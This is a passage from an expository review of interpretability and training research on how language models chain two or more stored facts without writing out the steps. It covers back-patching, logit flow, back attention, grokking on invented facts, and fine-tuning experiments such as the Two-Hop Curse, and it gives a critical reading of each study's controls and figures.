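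The difference is clearer for the transfer, which came earlier in failures in five models. In Llama 3 8B's failures it came at layer 7.5, well before the bridge entity was readable at layer 11.9, so the model might pass information on before it has finished the first hop. But the test was looser for failures, which tends to make an effect show up at earlier layers. In a success, blocking attention had to destroy the right answer, whereas in a failure any change in the generated text was enough.

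### Back-patching

If late layers lack the necessary facts, giving a late result to earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at one position in a later layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, but put the saved state into an earlier layer, such as layer 5, at the same position.
3. Let the model continue from there and generate its answer.

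The state then passes through layers 6 to 20 a second time. This gives the model more processing but no new information or weights. Back-patching at the subject repaired between 32 percent (Llama 2 13B) and 66 percent (Pythia 6.9B) of failures, and back-patching at the last token repaired 36 to 62 percent.

These figures count a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. Suppose that an irrelevant change to the activations had a 0.1 percent chance of producing the right answer. Over 496 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

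$$1 - 0.999^{496} \approx 0.39$$

Neighbouring pairs do nearly the same thing, so there are far fewer than 496 independent attempts. Still, a rate of 40 or even 60 percent means little without a control that inserts unrelated states, and Biran and colleagues report none. Their figure of 100 percent for questions the model already answered correctly has the same weakness, because it means that at least one pair left each answer correct, and many other pairs may have made it wrong.

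In most of the successful pairs at the last token, the state moved from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts. However, any disturbance in a low layer has more layers left in which to change the output, so this pattern supports the explanation only modestly.

### Back-patching with controls

*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) adds the missing control, a state from another prompt with a different answer. It samples 78 layer pairs and retests the best two. Moving a state from layer 16 to layer 13 succeeded 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent for the control. In a second run on 420 questions, the figures were 38.8 and 36.0 percent. Moving a state from layer 19 to layer 10 beat the control by 9 points in that run but fell 1 point below it on 420 fresh questions.

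The paper concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second hop. That seems right, although the move from 16 to 13 beat its control by 3 to 9 points in every run, so there may be a small real effect. Raw success rates are also a poor guide, since the control rate is around 30 percent.

The effect is larger for facts learned by fine-tuning. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught new facts to three Qwen2.5 models, which then correctly answered only 8 to 12 percent of two-hop questions about those facts. Moving the subject's state to the most effective layer raised this to between 44 and 54 percent. Using a state from an unrelated fact gave only 15 to 19 percent, so the content of the state matters.

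But the result doesn't fit the "too late" explanation well. The best source layers fell into an early group and a late group, and states from both groups worked when inserted into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that the information was available early enough, but not in a place where the middle layers could use it. Facts learned in fine-tuning may be stored in different places from facts learned in pretraining, so this result doesn't settle what happens in the John Lennon example.

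Images provide another test of timing, because a model must recognise a pictured glacier before it can recall a fact about it. *Too Late to Recall* reports that 11 of 14 models recalled fewer facts from a picture than their text-only counterparts did from a name. In three LLaVA models, whose recall dropped a lot, probes could identify the object well only from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, whose recall dropped little, probes succeeded from the early layers.

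The researchers then gave the LLaVA models the early MLP outputs that the text-only models had computed from the name. This repaired 35 percent of failures, while inserting the same outputs at random positions repaired 16 percent. Back-patching, with layers chosen in advance, repaired only 13 percent. The comparison supports the idea that a first hop that finishes late misses the early MLPs, though the inserted outputs may already have contained the facts in question. It does not support using back-patching to show this.

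### A deadline for the bridge entity

A more direct test is to supply the bridge entity at different layers and see at which layer it stops being useful. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) did this in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning. If the bridge entity is Japan, the experiment takes the model's representation of Japan from the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserts it, at a single layer, at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]".

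The insertion worked at layers 2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and at layers 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent, not far below the 22–34 percent that the models reached when the question named the country. The insertion failed at late layers. Since it worked at many neighbouring layers, the result is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of layer.

This is the best evidence here that a bridge entity has to be available by a certain depth. It doesn't establish that the entity arrives too late when models fail on their own, or show why late layers can't use it. Those layers may not store the second-hop fact, or they may store it in a form they can't apply to an intermediate result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the second problem in small transformers trained from scratch. For facts that had never served as a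 second hop in training, the upper layers had learned mainly to turn a finished answer into output.

### Logit flow and conflicting candidates

Yu and colleagues found a different kind of failure, in which the model gives the bridge entity as its answer. Their method, logit flow, traces which units raise the score of a prediction, and at which layers and positions. It splits the output of attention heads into units, much as the earlier formula did for MLPs. If a unit adds the vector $v$ to the residual stream $h$, its importance for the predicted token $s$ is

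$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

where each probability comes from applying the unembedding directly. This finds units in deep layers that promote the answer, but it misses earlier units that only prepare the way. Yu and colleagues therefore take the 300 most important attention units and use dot products to find which earlier MLP units activate them.

They first applied this to 889 one-hop questions in Llama 2 7B and found the four stages of recall mentioned earlier. For example, the answer to "Mozart's mother is" is Maria. At "Mozart", MLPs enrich the subject, and attention units then extract features that include both Maria and Leopold, his father. At "mother" and at the last token, MLPs combine these features with the relation, and attention and MLP units then extract "Maria".

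As a check, they compared the logits of the right answer and a conflicting one, such as Maria and Leopold. The gap was small at "Mozart" in every layer. At the later positions, it grew sharply after about layer 20.

The two-hop prompt "Mozart's mother's spouse is" has three plausible candidates: Leopold (the right answer), Maria (the bridge entity), and Constanze (Mozart's own spouse). In 568 chains containing only people, the right answer ranked highest of the three 52.3 percent of the time, the bridge entity 42.4 percent, and the subject's own relative 5.3 percent.

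The bridge entity does so well because of what the model stores at "mother". That position can't attend to "spouse", so its state is the same as in the one-hop prompt, and its top layers are set up to output "Maria". The last token drew more heavily on this position in failures, where activation patching attributed 5.4 percent of the total importance to it, compared with 1.7 percent in successes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 18.0 and 5.0 percent.

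The last token reads this information at about layer 28, after layers 7 to 20, which would normally enrich Maria as a subject, have run. The few remaining layers can still raise the score of "Leopold", but the same information raises the score of "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues say that their results partly agree with the "too late" explanation, but that the late layers do contain some of the knowledge for the second hop.

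### Back attention

Their remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer read the results of higher ones. The model runs once in full. An extra attention step then takes its queries from the states $h_s$ of a lower layer and its keys and values from the states $h_t$ of higher layers:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{h_s W_Q\,(h_t W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

Here $d'$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The model adds $B$ to the lower layer's input and computes the layers from there again. Unlike back-patching, this can move information between positions, and training determines what to move. In the Mozart example, the last token at layer 6 learned to read "mother" at layers 27 to 30. (Looped transformers also run layers again, but as part of their basic design.)

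Yu and colleagues added back attention at layer 6 of five pretrained models and trained only the new weights. On two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, accuracy rose in every model:

| Model | Before | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

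The "before" models had no training on the task, so some of the gain may come from fine-tuning rather than from access to higher layers. A fairer comparison would train the same number of new weights without that access. The addition experiment with small models trained from scratch is more convincing, because every model had the same training. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8 percent accuracy and a two-layer one reached 92.5 percent. A one-layer transformer with back attention reached 93.8 percent, with little more than half the parameters of the two-layer model.

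### Missing facts or a stronger rival?

In both explanations, the last token receives the bridge entity with too few layers left. In one, the late layers lack the fact, so the model never retrieves Yoko Ono. In the other, the model retrieves her, but she conflicts with another candidate, John Lennon, who scores higher.

Biran and colleagues' data suggest that both happen. Using Patchscopes, they could read the right answer at the last token in 33 to 65 percent of failures, compared with 71 to 86 percent of successes. These rates may be too high because the method allows many attempts per question, but that applies to successes as well as failures. In a good share of failures, then, the model seems to have retrieved the answer but not given it. Missing facts could explain only the other failures.

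How strongly the bridge entity competes with the answer probably depends on the question. Yu and colleagues studied chains of people, in which both are the same kind of thing. In the Dallas question, the features that promote capitals favour "Austin" over "Texas", so the bridge entity should compete less. But models can still give the bridge entity when it differs in kind from the answer. When Shi fine-tuned models on new facts, they gave the bridge entity in 25 to 56 percent of their two-hop errors, for example a country when the question asked for its head of state.

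The two studies may have found different failures partly because their questions are worded differently. In "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", both relations come before the subject, so the model can start on the second hop at "Imagine". In "Mozart's mother's spouse", it has to wait until "spouse". One way to separate the explanations is to remove only the direct contribution of "John Lennon" to the output, leaving his representation available to later layers. If "Yoko Ono" then became the top prediction, the model must have retrieved her but ranked her second.

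## Small transformers trained on invented facts

Llama's training text may well contain sentences that link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono, and filters can't catch every such link. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They generate the facts at random, so that no fact gives a clue to another, and they choose which two-hop questions the model sees in training. If the model correctly answers questions they left out, it can't have memorised the answers and must have derived them from other training examples, though not necessarily in two steps.

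### Learning to chain facts, long after memorising them

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of the relations, each linking it to a random entity, which gives 40,000 single, or "atomic", facts. Two atomic facts that share an entity yield an inferred fact. In the paper's example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" yield "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The model reads the first three tokens of the inferred fact (Barack, wife, born in) and has to predict the fourth (1964).

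The model saw all the atomic facts in training. A random 5 percent, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own. The other 38,000, the chained facts, also served as links in two-hop training examples. The easier of two tests uses new two-hop questions that combine chained facts, and the harder one uses questions that combine two isolated facts.

The amount of practice in chaining depends on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts:

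$$\phi = \frac{\text{two-hop examples in training}}{\text{chained atomic facts}}$$

At $\phi = 7.2$ there are 273,600 two-hop examples, or about 38 percent of those that the chained facts allow.

With this ratio, an 8-layer GPT-2-style model fitted its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never scored above 9.2 percent on the easier test. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps it scored close to 100 percent. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. On the harder test, the model still scored zero after 2 million steps.

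A higher ratio made the model generalise sooner. At $\phi = 18$ it scored 96.7 percent on the easier test before it had finished fitting the training data. But each chained fact leads on to only about 19 others, so at that ratio the training data contained about 95 percent of the possible combinations. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not speed up generalisation. Larger models learned in fewer steps but also failed the harder test.

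### The two-hop circuit

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to study the fully trained model. They found that layers 1 to 5 look up the first fact and leave the bridge entity at the position of the first relation ("wife" in the example). Layers 6 to 8 combine the bridge entity with the second relation and retrieve the answer.

The bridge entity was already readable in layer 5 when the model had only just fitted its training data. But replacing the state that contained it had little effect on the answer, so the model was probably mapping the three tokens directly to a memorised answer at that stage. The effect grew strongly as the model began to generalise. The model therefore learned to use the bridge entity in a second lookup only later in training.

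Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025, *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*) confirmed this with a more specific intervention. They copied the state at the first relation in one question to the same place in another. Suppose the first question begins with Ada's boss, and the second asks for Zoe's teacher's sister. If the copied state represents Ada's boss, the model should now answer the second question with the boss's sister. This worked mainly in the middle layers. It almost never worked before the model had generalised, even though the logit lens could already identify the bridge entity in 92 percent of cases. Like the swap of Texas for California, the test shows that the model applies the second hop to whatever bridge entity it is given.

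Wang and colleagues explain the switch from memorising to chaining by counting how many facts each method has to store. If $A$ is the number of chained atomic facts,

$$N_{\text{memorise}} = (1 + \phi)\,A, \qquad N_{\text{chain}} \le 2A$$

At $\phi = 7.2$, memorising takes 311,600 entries and chaining takes at most 76,000. Training includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the method that needs fewer entries in the long run. Stronger weight decay made the model generalise sooner, as this explanation predicts.

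### Why a second hop needs a second copy

The factor of 2 in the formula also explains why the model fails on isolated facts. Suppose its lower layers store the facts that Ada's boss is Ben and that Ben's sister is Cleo, and the model must output the sister of Ada's boss. By layer 5 it has retrieved Ben, but it can't return to the lower layers to look up his sister, so the upper layers need a second copy of that fact.

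Training creates this copy in the upper layers only if it reduces the error on some training example. When "Ben's sister is Cleo" appears on its own, the lower layers can supply the answer, so a second copy would add nothing. The copy helps only when the fact is the second link in a two-hop example. An isolated fact never appears in that position, so only the lower layers store it. Wang and colleagues confirmed that, on the harder test, layer 5 still contained the right bridge entity and the second relation. The upper layers had the inputs needed to look up the second fact but apparently had not stored it, which is the same fault as in the toy model with swapped layers.

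If this is right, an isolated fact should work as a first hop but fail as a second. Wang and colleagues couldn't test this, because their harder questions used isolated facts for both hops. Ye and colleagues tested the two hops separately and found that the model learned to use isolated facts as first hops, but never as second hops. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment, the scores were over 80 percent for the first hop and almost zero for the second.

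Ye and colleagues also removed some chained facts from the second position only. The model could still use them as first hops, but it failed every question that needed them as second hops. The more often a fact had served as a second hop in training, the sooner the model could answer new questions that used it there. These results are hard to explain unless the model learns a fact separately for each position.

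Measurements of storage capacity also suggest that models store each fact twice when they answer two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step. Earlier work had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits of facts per parameter, so a model that needs two copies of each fact should have room for only about half as many facts. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about invented people. The results fitted two copies per fact much better than one copy or a separate entry for every two-hop answer. When the models wrote out the intermediate step, the results suggested a single copy. This evidence is indirect, since the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter even on one-hop questions, and probes failed to find the bridge entity.

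Storing two facts at the right depths may not be enough for a model to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that forcing the first fact into earlier layers than the second did not produce two-hop reasoning in a fine-tuned model.

### Comparison needs only one copy

Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two entities. Each of 1,000 entities had one of 20 possible values for each attribute, such as age, and the model had to predict whether one entity was younger than, older than or the same age as another. This time 10 percent of the atomic facts were isolated. The model again generalised only after very long training, but it then succeeded on isolated facts too.

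To compare two ages, the model can look up both at the same time. Patching showed that the lower layers retrieve each age at its own entity's position and the upper layers only compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough. The contrast strongly supports the storage explanation because it rules out the simpler idea that transformers can't reason with facts they have only seen alone.

### How much data longer chains need

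Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the task to three and four hops. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, and every question starts from one of 100 people, so there are $100 \times 20^k$ possible questions with $k$ hops. The table gives the smallest of the training sets tried with which the model answered more than 80 percent of new questions correctly.

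| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 40,000 | 800,000 | 16 million |
| Training questions needed | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Share of possible questions | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy on new questions | 99.9% | 94.6% | 100% |

Each additional hop multiplied the training data the model needed by ten. When trained on a million four-hop questions, half the number in the table, it answered only 6.3 percent of new ones. In a smaller dataset with 10 relations, the requirement rose from 4,000 questions for two hops to 20,000 for three and 80,000 for four. Yao and colleagues conclude that the requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops, $k$. Three chain lengths are few for such a claim. The team also didn't try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions in the larger dataset, so the increase from two to three hops could be more than tenfold.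 But starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't change the requirements in the larger dataset, and in the smaller one, larger models needed as much data as the small model.

The amount of training data needed seems to depend on the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from just 20,000 examples. It still had to chain four facts, so chain length alone doesn't explain the amount of data usually needed.

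Yao and colleagues reduced the data needed for four-hop questions with a curriculum, training first on two-hop questions, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones. The model needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Even counting the 132,000 easier questions, this is less than an eighth of the data. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start helped only a little, so the order matters. Under the curriculum, the first lookup formed early and later stages built on it, whereas in training without a curriculum the lookups for all three bridge entities appeared together, at around step 17,000. The data needed still grew with the number of hops, from 40,000 three-hop questions to 100,000 four-hop ones.

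### How many layers longer chains need

In Yao and colleagues' questions, the person's name comes after the relations, and the model follows the whole chain at the last token. To find where each hop happens, they replaced the residual stream at that token with one from a question that differed in only one entity along the chain. In the four-hop model, changing the first entity had its largest effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Later entities had their effects in deeper layers. This is direct causal evidence, in chains longer than two hops, for the layered account's claims that the hops happen in order across layers and that the model uses the intermediate entities.

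They also trained shallower models on the smaller dataset, which gave these accuracies:

| | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Three hops | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Four hops | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To exceed 90 percent accuracy, the models need three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. At the 80 percent threshold that Yao and colleagues use for data, four layers are enough for both three and four hops, which fits logarithmic growth as well as linear growth. The chains are therefore too short to show which kind of growth is correct.

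The theoretical argument for linear growth relies on the order of the words. Because the relations come first, the model processes them without knowing whom the question is about. The last four tokens (the name, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon) can learn about the relations only through attention. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and vectors of $d$ numbers with $p$ bits each, they receive at most $4LHdp$ bits. Yao and colleagues then construct two relations that can be chained in at least $(3/2)^k$ ways, each with a different overall effect. Telling these apart takes more than $k/2$ bits, so $4LHdp$ must be at least $k/2$, or

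$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

The proof assumes that the name doesn't influence where the heads attend, and that there are at least $k + 2$ entities. Its bound is also weak for models of realistic size. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit numbers, $8pdH$ is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't rule out a single layer following a chain of a million hops. The evidence that four hops take more layers than two comes from the experiments.

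The doubling method needs only logarithmic depth for chains in the prompt, but it doesn't carry over to stored facts, because the model can't look up Ben's sister until it has found Ben. To work on both hops at once, it would have to combine the relations into something like "boss's sister" before it knew whose boss was meant. A combined relation must give the right answer for every possible person, which takes far more space than a pointer to one position. A wide enough model might do this for a small set of people, which the theorem allows because extra width can compensate for missing layers. The models that Yao and colleagues trained resolved the chain one hop at a time.

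Chen, Peng and Wu proved their limit without assuming anything about attention, but Yao and colleagues point out that it concerns a harder task. In that task, each function takes a second input, which the prompt lists separately from the functions.

### Adding two-hop examples

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested whether more two-hop examples would help. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people, written in ordinary sentences. Each person has a friend and an enemy, so the model can be asked when someone's friend was born. For one group of people, the researchers tried adding training text in nine different formats or mixtures of formats, eight of which included two-hop examples. In the best case, GPT-2 correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about members of this group who weren't in its question-and-answer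 training. For people outside the group, it scored 1 or 2 percent on two-hop questions in all nine cases, although in the best case it correctly answered 82 percent of the one-hop questions about them.

The model scored 2 percent when the only examples were ones that spelled out the bridge entity. With examples that left it out, it scored 54 percent when they were written as sentences and 71 percent when they were in a compact notation. Since the examples covered the same people as the test, the model may have answered some questions by recalling two-hop facts stated in the training text. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations about particular people. The failures don't show which hop went wrong, because the friends and enemies of people outside the group were also outside it.

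High accuracy can also mislead in models that do generalise. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied transformers that reuse their layers, and added examples with the isolated facts in the second position only. Accuracy rose late in training, as in grokking, but the correct answers didn't depend on finding the bridge entity in the middle layers. These models later failed to combine new facts with old ones.

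### Training the upper layers directly

Zhang and colleagues tested their claim that, for single facts, the upper layers only turn a finished answer into output. When they blocked attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8, the model still answered most one-hop questions. Blocking attention between the two relations in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero. A linear map also reproduced the work of the upper layers almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. These results are compatible with the storage explanation, and make clear that practice on single facts doesn't help because the model finishes the lookup before the upper layers begin. Zhang and colleagues then tried to supply the missing ability without any further two-hop examples.

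They then trained layers 6 to 8 on the isolated facts, presented in the same form as the bridge entity and relation that those layers receive during a two-hop question. After 3.5 million steps of ordinary training, 7,750 steps of this training substantially improved accuracy on both kinds of question that the model had failed. This result is the most direct confirmation that the fault is in the upper layers.

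Two simpler versions used the ordinary token vectors of atomic facts as input. In one, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper four layers extra training on these facts. In the other, they removed the facts from the normal training data and trained the lower and upper halves on them separately.

| Training | First fact isolated | Second fact isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | over 80% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
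| Extra training for upper half | about 6% | nearly 100% | about 4% |
| Separate training for each half | 25% | high | 15% |

Both versions fix the second hop but make the first worse. Zhang and colleagues got better overall results by sharing weights between the two halves, which turns the model into a looped transformer.

### Moving facts to the second position

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the training data of an 8-layer GPT-2-like model. An atomic fact normally begins with the entity ("Ben") in the first position and the relation ("sister") in the second. In a two-hop question, the bridge entity forms at the second position and the second relation is in the third. They therefore also trained the model on a copy of every atomic fact with a meaningless token in front, which moves the entity to the second position and the relation to the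 third.

On a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on chains of isolated facts rose from near zero to 100 percent. On a graph as large as the one Wang and colleagues used, accuracy also rose but stayed below 100 percent in the training time available. The method failed if only the isolated facts appeared in the new format or if the training data contained no two-hop examples.

The storage explanation doesn't obviously predict this success, since the lower layers alone could still answer the shifted facts. The chained facts may explain it. The upper layers already store them as second hops, so the model may learn to use those layers to answer the new format, and then store isolated facts there too. Venuto and Venuto similarly suggest that the shared format connects the two kinds of fact. But they measured only accuracy, so it is unknown where their model stores the isolated facts.

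### The identity bridge

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models without two-hop examples, but added examples in which the model reads a bridge entity and repeats it, such as "Ben" followed by "Ben". They reasoned that training on separate facts alone doesn't teach a model to treat Ben as the same entity when it is an output and when it is an input. With one possible relation for the first hop, models went from failing two-hop questions to nearly 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations increased to nine, although stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of it.

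The model doesn't necessarily take two steps, however. Lin and colleagues obtained similar results with a one-layer model that gives each input token $x$ a list of output scores $W_x$ and adds the lists:

$$\text{scores} = W_{\text{Ada}} + W_{\text{boss}} + W_{\text{sister}}$$

Suppose "Ada" gives 3 points to Ben, 1 to Cleo and 0 to Dora, who is someone else's sister. "Boss" adds 2 to every boss's score. "Sister" subtracts 4 from every boss's score and adds 4 to every sister's. The totals are 1 for Ben, 5 for Cleo and 4 for Dora, so the model correctly answers "Cleo" without looking up Ben's sister.

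The method works only because "Ada" gives Cleo points, although no training example links them. The repetition examples teach the model to give Ben points when it reads "Ben", and the fact about his sister teaches it to give Cleo points too. Gradient descent tends to find solutions in which similar lists share a pattern. Because "Ada" must also give Ben points, its list comes to give Cleo some points as well. Lin and colleagues prove that in this simplified model, with one relation per hop, the method succeeds with the repetition examples and fails without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified setting.

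Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. When they added relations, standard GPT-2 models lost accuracy in much the same way as the one-layer model. With stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights, the internal state for "Ada's boss" moved closer to the one for "Ben", which may be a sign of real chaining. When Venuto and Venuto tried repetition examples on their own graph, with 20 relations at each hop and no two-hop training, the model scored zero.

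## Large models fine-tuned on invented facts

Unlike small transformers trained from scratch only on facts that researchers supply, a model such as GPT-4o has been trained on an enormous amount of text and may have learned to chain facts in general. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning large models on invented facts. The models could recall the facts but couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step, and the researchers took this as a sign of a general failure. The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, adds an experiment in which models do combine an invented fact with a real one, and draws much more cautious conclusions.

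### Russ, Hay and Showing

Each of the 693 invented chains has two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity. Every name is a single Llama 3 token, which is why some are ordinary words.

For 450 chains, the training data contained four kinds of question and answer: one for each fact, the two-hop question answered with a chain of thought, and the same question answered directly. For the other 243 chains it contained only the two single facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. With 30 wordings of each, that makes

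$$(450 \times 4 + 243 \times 2) \times 30 = 68{,}580$$

training examples. The two facts of a chain never appeared in the same one, except in the worked two-hop answers for the 450.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts, Llama 3 8B perfectly. They also did well on the test questions when they could write out the bridge entity, though GPT-4o surprisingly did worse than GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer directly, all four performed at chance, and Llama 3 8B scored zero.

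Accuracy alone could miss partial learning, since a model might raise the right city's probability slightly without ranking it first. For the two open models, the researchers also compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. A model that had learned only that the answer was one of the invented cities would have the same loss on both. The two losses stayed almost identical throughout training, so the models had apparently learned nothing about which city went with which question.

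This is less surprising given that small transformers also scored zero when both links were isolated facts, as they are in all 243 test chains. The large models also had little training in chaining. Their ratio of two-hop examples to chained facts was 450/900, or 0.5. Wang and colleagues used the same measure, and their small models needed very long training even at a ratio of 7.2, whereas the large models went through the data once. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the low ratio may have put too little pressure on the models to learn chaining.

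### Two facts in one document or one prompt

Llama 3 8B did answer some of the test questions directly when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document ("Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing."). But it may not have chained the facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that "Showing" now follows "Russ" in the training text, so the model can learn to associate the two without going through Hay.

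To make the same-document test harder, the researchers put facts about other people between the two facts. With three other chains in the document, accuracy fell to about 5 percent but stayed above chance. With ten, accuracy was at chance, although the loss was still slightly lower than on shuffled answers. In the discussion below the summary of *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a reader objected that even these results could come from association, because a model that remembers which names and cities shared a document will sometimes pick the right city. One of the researchers agreed that success in the same-document test probably shouldn't count as true reasoning. The reader later reran the test with three other chains, got about 25 percent on one run, and became more confident that the model was reasoning. However, such a document contains four cities, so picking one of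 them at random would also give 25 percent.

Llama 3 8B could also answer directly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts along with ten other chains in random order. Here attention can follow the links, as it does in the induction tasks. Not all large models do this well. *Physics of Language Models* describes a similar test on models trained from scratch on a trillion tokens. The prompt contains three people's birth years and statements about who was born in the same year as whom, so guessing scores 33 percent. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50 percent, and lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that Balesni and colleagues used, was trained on 15 times as much text, which may explain why Llama does better.

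### Training particular layers and activations

If a model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, it can't chain them in one forward pass. Balesni and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain a score of zero, because if facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be around 50 percent.

They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

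1. Train only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts, such as who Russ is married to.
2. Train only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, such as where Hay was born.
3. Train all layers on the two-hop questions.

They went through these stages twice. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so the test was not entirely fair. A more basic problem may be that in stage 2 the layers learn about Hay from text containing the word "Hay", but in the two-hop question they receive whatever the lower layers have produced for "Russ's spouse", which may be quite different.

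A second attempt addressed this more directly by rewarding the model for representing Hay at the end of the phrase that describes him or her. The researchers added a term to the usual training loss,

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + c\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $c$ is a small constant and $L_{\text{aux}}$ depends on the residual stream after layer 10. They tried two versions. One applied the logit lens and rewarded a high probability for "Hay". The other rewarded similarity to the vector with which the model represents the token "Hay" before the first layer.

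Neither version raised two-hop accuracy. The models learned to represent the bridge entity in the training questions, but this didn't carry over to the test questions, so the experiment can't show whether a model that had found the right bridge entity would use it. The added term also didn't reward the model for using the bridge entity in a second lookup.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

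In the revised version, the researchers replaced the second fact with one the model already knew. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 separate sets of about 20 facts. Each fact linked an invented person to a real thing, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model about properties of those things, such as who created Nadia's favourite language.

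The model recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the natural ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss was clearly lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones. No text links Nadia to Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, so the model can't have memorised the answer. This is good evidence of latent two-hop reasoning, but the model failed on roughly two thirds of the questions for which it seems to have known both facts. Its accuracy also varied a lot between kinds of question.

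The revised experiment follows a design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), which also tested the reverse arrangement. In one dataset, the new fact comes first. The model is fine-tuned on the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo, having learned in pretraining that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. In the other, the new fact comes second. The model learned in pretraining that the Sensoji temple is in Tokyo, and is fine-tuned on the fact that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe. In both cases, OLMo-7b ranked the right answers to two-hop questions higher after fine-tuning on the new facts. A better rank is a weaker result than a correct answer, and it appeared only at some learning rates.

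To find where the new facts were stored, Feng and colleagues asked how much one component's new weights would help if the rest of the model kept its old ones. If $R$ is the log probability of the right answer, $W_C$ the old weights of component $C$ and $W'_C$ the new ones, its score is

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

They estimated these scores with gradients. The highest scores for new first facts were in early to middle MLPs at the person's name, and those for new second facts were in late MLPs at the last token. Fine-tuning only the early layers let the model use new facts as first hops but not as second hops, and fine-tuning only the late layers did the reverse. This closely matches the layered account and means that controlling where a fact is stored does matter when the other fact is natural.

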